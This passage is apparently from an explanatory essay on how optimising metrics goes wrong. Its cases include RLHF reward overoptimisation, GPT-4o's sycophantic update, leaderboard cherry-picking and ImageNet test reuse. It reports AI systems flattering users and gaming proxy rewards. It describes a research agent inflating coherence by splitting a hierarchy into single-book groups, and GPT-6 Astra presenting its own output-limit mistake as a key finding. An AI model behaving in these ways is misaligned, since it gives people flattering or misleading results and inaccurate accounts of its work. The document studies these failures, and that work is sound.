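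A platform that removes fake followers pays for the checks and then has to report fewer users, while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have trusted the inflated numbers. Hennessy and Goodhart find a similar conflict in their model. Statisticians who care only about accurate predictions choose weights that encourage more manipulation than is best for society, because the burden of that manipulation falls on other people.

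Platforms sometimes act against gaming, as YouTube did when it stopped rewarding views. They have the least incentive to do so when gaming increases the engagement they sell to advertisers.

Bevan and Hood note that ministers in the English system could appear to want good figures and to avoid looking for gaming. They recommend independent audits of the data, in-person inspections, and some randomness in what inspectors check and when, so that managers know the general standard but cannot prepare for the exact test.

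## Language models trained and judged by scores

Training a language model makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Any flaw in the score can therefore shape the model, even though nobody set out to exploit it. The model does not first have to find out what the score rewards, as a hospital manager would before gaming a target.

### How ratings become a reward

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three stages.

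1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
2. They train a reward model to give every answer a number, r, so that the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers.
3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The training software then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

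The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call standard for this purpose. In its simplest form it is

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 73%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probability or the loss.

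Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person has read. The method can work very well. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. Some tasks, such as writing formal proofs, have a more dependable score than ratings because a computer can check the answers.

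*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how the method can go wrong. Before training, a model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model overvalues some feature of the bad answer. Suppose the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, respectively. If developers subtract the penalty β × KL for straying from the original model, fully successful training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

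| Penalty strength, β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | under 0.1% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. As the penalty weakens, the bad answer comes to dominate. The reward rises throughout. Before training, the reward was positively correlated with quality, so testing it on ordinary answers would have revealed little wrong.

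### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Tracking this rise and fall in a real model would take many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its output the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and measured how the gold score changed.

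They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N selection: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here the starting model's gold score is 0, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each method. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/2b. The gold score peaks there and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

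The KL divergence of best-of-N selection is log N − (N − 1)/N, so each distance corresponds to a particular number of answers, N. The curve below uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Distance, d | KL | Answers to choose from, N | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Selection therefore moves slowly towards the harmful region. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its starting point, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced. It also needs a larger KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimise.

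Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is some evidence against the claim by Maier and colleagues that nobody can locate the point of decline in advance, though Gao and colleagues could make the forecast only because they had the gold score to fit the formula to.

Larger reward models produced higher gold scores and less decline. More comparisons also helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

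Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain why the gold score fell, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors were of another kind, such as heavy-tailed ones, or that something besides random error was involved. They mainly suspect the extremal cause in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. For example, longer answers might always be better among the training examples, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in those examples.

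One of their samples also shows a weakness in the gold score. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole as "a structural vulnerability", which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, though most people would surely prefer the sponge.

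The experiment measured how far a small reward model's scores departed from a larger one's, but not how far the larger one's departed from human judgments. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Both kinds of reward model also shared an architecture, so they may have shared errors that the gold score could not reveal. The language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the researchers advised caution in applying the curves to more capable models.

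### What later work confirmed and changed

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, 2024) reports similar deterioration with these, often before training has gone through the data once. *RePO* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted the results of another direct method, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

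But a rise followed by a fall is only one possible pattern. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point for best-of-N and similar methods. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because quality never declines in the first case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports an example without a decline, in which a prompt change raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The higher score was misleading because the model was imitating the expected wording. It identified defects no more precisely than before, though its measured performance did not get worse.

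Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of rating data affects the result. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best attainable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Moving further from the original model therefore stops helping once K exceeds about log M. Adding data also has steeply diminishing returns. In the simplest form of the rule, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the best attainable improvement by only about 40%.

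The experiment tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the formula fitted well. But for the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted about equally well, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the square root. The experiment selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. It did not train a new language model, and no humans supplied ratings.

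*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that compare two stories and give a written verdict. Some gave only the verdict, while others reasoned first. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the better peak result in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by a larger gold model.

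Writing models trained by reasoning judges also tended to decline more after their peak. In one comparison, such a model rose to 803 Elo points, a rating calculated from wins and losses, and then fell to 501. By that stage, a model trained by an off-the-shelf judge, which had no special training in judging stories, was at 542. A judge could also become less useful as it became more accurate. A version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

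Developers who choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test are therefore relying on another proxy. The test contains answers people wrote before any optimisation, but training soon produces answers unlike them. Raychev and colleagues did not establish that this mismatch explains their result, and the two kinds of judge differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned.

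These conclusions also depend on how well the gold model reflects human preferences. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of the human-written pairs, but nobody checked it against human opinion of the trained models' stories. In one of the settings where verdict-only training did better, 94% of the best-rated model's stories opened with the same line. A different model, used to compare stories from two settings, favoured the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

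Their other results only partly support the view that more optimisation is dangerous. Larger judges helped, even when they were bigger than the model being trained. In one set of runs, weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so the penalty had been too strong by the gold model's standard. Under reasoning judges, though, the largest writing model peaked after about 130 training steps, while one half its size peaked at about 320.

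Developers can also keep collecting ratings on the model's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k such rounds would add b × d × log k to the final gold score, if a and b stayed the same. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining slows the decline but gives smaller gains each time.

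### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the new model's responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

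A hypothetical example shows how adding a useful signal can favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins on the main signal alone, but the flattering reply wins by 1.5 to 1.4 if the two signals have equal weight. The flattering reply wins whenever thumbs ratings have more than two-thirds the weight of the main signal.

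Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared. OpenAI says such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The company had just added the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal to training. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on that measure, whether or not its answers had improved.

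OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this kind of sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who judge the answers instead of improving the answers. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

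OpenAI judged the new model to be worse than the old one, and worse than its metrics indicated. The evidence for the cause is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal but kept the other changes.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promising to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. Training against a visible symptom would be riskier. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that penalising a visible sign of shortcuts made the sign rarer, but this did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

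### A research agent that broke its own hierarchy

Language models now also choose how to train other models. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of this in Amazon's book recommendation system. A language model agent proposed changes, ran the training, and kept each change that improved a chosen metric.

One of the two projects sorted millions of books into a hierarchy of groups, like the shelves and sub-shelves of a shop. The metric was coherence, the average similarity of books within a group, with the top level counting for half the score. The agent found that it could raise coherence by allowing many more groups, because smaller groups contain more similar books. But the deeper levels broke down into single-book groups, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing.

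The engineers then restricted the hierarchy's structure and added a measure of group size. The model now had to meet three criteria: coherence, how closely each group kept to one genre, and the size of the typical group. The agent never met all three at once in 15 runs with over 150 experiments. Chandran and colleagues infer that the criteria conflict, so no setting of this kind of model would satisfy them all. That seems likely but is not proved, since the agent could have missed a solution. The engineers decided to address the problem in a separate step after training.

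The agent had improved the score by making a permitted change. It had not tampered with the measurement, because it could not edit the evaluation code. Chandran and colleagues regard teaching an agent to question its metric as an unsolved problem.

The same project shows why people use such agents anyway. Coherence eventually reached 0.735, compared with 0.348 for a version that engineers had tuned by hand. In the other project, which involved predicting a customer's next book, the agent's system included the right book among six suggestions 6.90% of the time, compared with 3.79% for the hand-tuned version. The agent also noticed that about 83% of the books could never be suggested because they had no purchase data, and it devised a way to include them using their text, although nobody had asked for this and the metric did not reward it.

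These results come from stored data, and the study did not test whether customers were better served. The 6.90% was the best result from 11 evaluation dates, so part of it was luck. The average was 6.18%, which is still a large improvement.

### Picking the best score on a public leaderboard

Companies that publish only the best of several scores benefit from luck. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. A high position brings publicity, so companies have a strong reason to aim for one.

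*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on the leaderboard and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. In their own trial, the researchers submitted the same model to the leaderboard twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

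LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical models' margins of error overlap. The trial therefore found no fault in the scoring. But a company exploits random error when it publishes the best of many scores. The margins were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

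The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues' simulation put the gain at about 50 points for 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. LMArena objects that the result depends on the spread of scores, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new visitors vote on the released model. More votes mean smaller errors, so this estimate is compatible with a gain of 20 points when there are fewer votes. LMArena's figure is the better guide for a model that has been public for a while, but it is a poor guide to launch day, when the ranking gets the most attention.

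LMArena also argues that helping companies find their best model is good. If the versions really differ, some of the winner's lead is real. LMArena says that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Simon Willison objected on his weblog that this last rule still lets a company release the highest scorer and hide the rest. LMArena has since promised to mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes if the company tested more than 10 versions at once.

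Fresh votes remove the luck, but not the advantage of a model that developers have fitted to voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from the leaderboard. Raising the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that this is weak evidence about scores from human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment does leave open whether the effect extends to human votes. If it does, collecting more votes would not correct it, because the new voters would share the tastes the model was trained to match.

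## Where optimising a metric works

Machine learning has advanced largely through competition over single numbers, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that optimising a metric leads to results far from optimal. Most of this competition takes place on benchmarks, which combine examples for training models with a separate test set on which researchers compete for the best score. In the 2010s the leading benchmark was ImageNet, where models had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

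According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test sets away, because if they repeatedly see their scores, they can tune their models to the quirks of particular examples. Instead, researchers put test sets on the internet and reused them for years. "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did," writes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

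### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs to find out whether years of competition had produced real progress. They took images uploaded to the same website as the originals at around the same time, and gave paid workers similar instructions for choosing them. They then used both sets to test models from a decade of research. The table gives the share of photographs for which a model's first guess was right.

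| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (a method older than deep learning) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, yet the order of the models barely changed. A straight line describes the relationship well:

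new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that led another by 10 points on the original test therefore led it by about 11 on the new one. If the later models owed their higher scores to tuning on the old photographs, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten categories, the slope was 1.7, so a 10-point lead grew to about 17.

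Chance explains only about 1 point of the drop with a test set this large. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder, and they have some evidence. For every candidate photograph, they knew what share of the workers had picked it for its category. The main test set matched the original on this measure as closely as possible. When they used the photographs workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test and about 14 points higher than on the main one. All these photographs had correct labels and came from the same source, so a small change in how they were selected moved the scores more than most of the progress since AlexNet. The experiment cannot rule out that reuse had inflated every model's original score by a similar amount.

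The scores therefore did not reliably predict a model's accuracy on other data, and claims that computers had overtaken humans at recognising images deserved more doubt than they got. But pursuing higher scores did produce better models. This is a better result than the benign form of Goodhart's law, in which the goal keeps improving but the measure can no longer be used to distinguish the best options, because here the scores could still be used to rank the models.

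A new test set of the same kind can detect only overfitting. An experiment with a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, gives more direct evidence on whether ImageNet accuracy was a good proxy for better learning methods. Researchers filled ImageNot with noisy data from the web and matched it to ImageNet only in size. Hardt reports that when they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that six algorithms that had raised scores on ImageNet brought similar gains on ImageNot.

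This happened even though the ImageNet competition's metric was crude. It counted an answer as right if the official label was among the model's five guesses. In an example from *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a model shown a photograph of a dog sitting on a street could guess three breeds of dog, a mailbox and a street sign. All five are plausible, but the model gets no credit if the official label is something else. The models' rankings still stayed largely consistent when researchers used stricter or more sensible metrics.

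This work aimed to find a better method of recognising images. None of the experiments tested whether the resulting products served people well. Hardt also accepts the usual objections to benchmarks, including that they perpetuate biases and exploit the workers who label the data.

### Why test sets survive heavy reuse

Reusing a test set can quickly make its scores misleading. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The team flips every answer in the sets that score below 50%, then takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will score about 60% on the test, but on new questions they would be right only half the time.

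*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) summarises what theory predicts when k models are scored on n test examples. If researchers choose all the models in advance, the errors in the scores are on the order of √(log k / n), or about 3 percentage points for the team above. If they choose each model after seeing earlier scores, the bias can reach the order of √(k / n), or about 32 points for the same team. Researchers do look at earlier scores, so something else must have kept the bias small on ImageNet.

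One possible explanation is that researchers use only a little of the information in the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard designed to limit how much information the scores reveal.

1. The leaderboard compares a team's new submission with the team's best published score.
2. If the submission is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
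3. Otherwise it shows the old best score again.

With a margin of 1 point, a team's score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models it submits. The team that guessed at random would mostly see the same score repeated, so it could not tell which guesses to reverse. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. ImageNet did not use this rule, but researchers may have followed something like it by building only on models that beat the record.

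Another explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that the models resemble one another. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and measured how often both were right or both were wrong about a photograph. This happened 85% of the time, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right about 27.8% of the photographs and all were wrong about 4.7%. When two models behave this similarly, a test set that happens to inflate one model's score also inflates the other's, so their ranking is more reliable than their scores.

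Standard theory guarantees that a test set of 50,000 photographs can measure about 257,000 models to within 1 point, with 95% probability, if researchers choose the models in advance. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues' practical figures do not cover models chosen after researchers saw ImageNet scores, so similarity is probably only part of the explanation.

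Both explanations depend on how researchers worked in the ImageNet era, when everyone trained on the same data and tested one task. Hardt argues that language models have weakened these protections. Developers train them on huge amounts of web text, which may include material much like the test, so a worse model can score higher because it was better prepared. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked quite differently on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings agreed much more closely after the researchers prepared every model for the task, which suggests that the disagreement came partly from unequal preparation and that this part can be fixed.

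Combining many tasks into one ranking can also make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose a benchmark orders models by average rank, and model A beats model B on two tasks but loses to it on a third. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join the benchmark, coming last on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third. A's average worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Even a ranking on a single task is distorted when companies publish only the best of many private scores, as they did on Chatbot Arena.

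### A checker that accepts only valid proofs

Checking a formal proof leaves hardly any error to exploit, whereas ImageNet accuracy contained large errors that happened not to change the ranking. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. A mathematician writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the computer accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

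In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

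Whether the checker accepts a text is a dependable metric because, barring a fault in the checker, any text it accepts really proves the formal statement. Searching a trillion texts instead of a thousand therefore only makes the search more likely to find a real proof. Essay-scoring software, by contrast, gave high marks to nonsense, so a stronger search would find more nonsense.

A formal statement may still not mean what people intended. Suppose someone formalises the Riemann hypothesis but covers only zeros with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement is trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but mathematicians would learn nothing new about prime numbers. People have to catch such mistakes by reading the statement, which is far shorter than the proof. It helps if experts agree on the wording before anyone has a proof to defend.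 *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis that mathematicians can compare other versions with, available in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, not just know that it is valid. Someone reading a line a second without sleep would need more than six months to read 17 million lines, and might still not understand why the hypothesis is true. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean accepts both versions, so mathematicians need another way to judge readability.

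The check shows that the finished proof is correct, but it is not evidence of how Anthropic trained Claude or of whether a proof checker supplied the reward.

### Can a single number express any goal?

A more general defence of metrics comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of such a reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They held that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods with several separate objectives as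 solutions for special cases.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew et al., 2021) argues that some aspects of intelligence require several rewards, and that relying on a single scalar reward for general-purpose AI would create an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even if it did produce intelligence.

Weighted averages can miss balanced options that other single metrics would pick. Suppose three plans score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two objectives. Whatever the weights, one of the lopsided plans averages at least 5 and the balanced plan averages 4, so a weighted average never picks the balanced plan. Ranking the plans by the lower of their two scores does pick it, and that is also a single metric.

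Adding up rewards step by step creates a stricter limit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and should turn left in both or right in both. The combined reward for the left–left and right–right routes equals the combined reward for left–right and right–left, because each pair of routes includes every possible turn in each room once. The two matching routes therefore cannot both earn more than the two mixed ones. Making the reward for the second turn depend on the first as well would solve the problem.

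Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a scalar reward, added up over time with a discount for delay, can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | Preferences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Being unable to rank a longer life against a freer one |
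| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring each of three holidays to the next, in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better | Preferring a coin toss to simply choosing between two equally sick patients |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any added risk of a death, however small, for any convenience |
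| Temporal indifference | A delay reduces the importance of what follows by the same factor, whatever it is | Caring less about later pleasures but just as much about later pains |

Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis. It holds only if no reasonable goal breaks these conditions, and some of the examples look reasonable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means excluding goals whose outcomes cannot be compared or whose values cannot be measured on a common scale.

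Even if every goal met the conditions, a suitable scalar would exist but people might still be unable to write it down. The theorem derives the reward from a complete set of preferences, which somebody would first have to know. If outcomes differ in just 20 yes-or-no respects, there are more than a million to rank, plus the gambles between them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives efficient algorithms that construct a reward whenever one exists, but they also need a precise description of the task and its environment. Even a known formula for the reward is of little use if it contains a quantity that nobody can measure, such as the well-being of a community.

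Thomas and Uminsky's argument depends only on this practical difficulty. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true utility is also a single number, but the recommender still does harm because its designers optimise only part of that utility. The reward hypothesis counters the objection that human goals are too complex to express as a single number, but it doesn't give a company that has only click data a way to measure those goals.

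### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

If metrics work best where people can write down and check the goal, AI should perform better on such tasks than on others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) believe this is happening. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks, where a test can establish success, and open-ended ones, where somebody has to judge the work. They note that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, so rapid progress on those may give a misleading picture of progress on open-ended ones.

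Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which AI agents produced two research papers. Experts who had published on the same topics scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both rejections. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewers also found the writing nearly impossible to understand. Two papers are a very small sample, though the reviewers made the same main criticisms of both.

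Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an October round of 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work requiring judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

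A second round followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A company choosing between them by the index would have missed this difference.

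These results fit the idea that optimisation is more successful when the goal is checkable, but they don't isolate that effect. Open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and need more background knowledge, and none of the tests varied how easy a task was to check while keeping everything else the same. Verifiable tasks can also require new ideas. Only the final check of the Riemann hypothesis proof was mechanical. Finding the proof took ideas that had escaped mathematicians for more than 160 years, and Alpöge guided only part of the work. The gap can also close for individual tasks. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts at the first attempt most of the time.

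## Using several measures and asking people directly

When no test can verify that a system meets its goal, Thomas and Uminsky recommend judging it by several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people the system affects.

Thomas and Uminsky argue for using a slate of metrics because several are harder to game at once than one. They take two examples from a 2009 article by Andrew Likierman. The law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and client service. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company, measured performance over three time horizons. Thomas and Uminsky do not say whether gaming fell at either company. They also warn against combining a slate into a single score, but Clifford Chance had to combine its criteria in some way because each bonus is a single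 sum of money.

Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist at the *New York Times*, argues for qualitative accounts because nobody can foresee everything users will experience, or choose in advance all the metrics that would detect it. A later case at OpenAI supports his argument, as expert testers sensed a problem with the flattering GPT-4o update that its launch metrics had missed.

Thomas and Uminsky cite methods for involving people but don't report results from them. With a toolkit from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, designers ask whose interests they have assumed without consulting the people concerned. The Diverse Voices method is a way to gather feedback on technology policy from underrepresented groups. Thomas and Uminsky recommend involving such people while designers are still choosing the metrics.

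### A weighted sum is still one metric

Suppose a feed has ten slots, and each holds either a post that starts a discussion or a post that informs. The company has one metric for each kind, which counts the posts of that kind. Users want both, so the feed's value to them is the two counts multiplied together. The best feed has five of each and a value of 25.

| What the company maximises | Discussion posts | Informative posts | Worth to the user |
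|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion + 0.9 × informative | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Discussion + 1.1 × informative | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Discussion, with at least 3 informative posts | 7 | 3 | 21 |

No weight here makes a mixed feed score best, just as no weighted average ranks the balanced plan first. A small change in the weight switches the whole feed from one extreme to the other. Requiring at least 3 informative posts achieves most of the attainable value, even though 3 is not the ideal minimum.

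Maximising a sum of metrics will often select both kinds of post if each further post of one kind adds less to its score than the last. But a large enough gain on one metric can always offset a loss on another. A floor limits this by keeping a metric from falling below a set minimum, however much another gains.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* when they used a language model to build feeds from users' written descriptions. When a single prompt covered both relevance and quality, posts on topics that users had ruled out still got high ratings because they met the other criteria. The researchers therefore had the model remove unsuitable posts first and rate only the rest.

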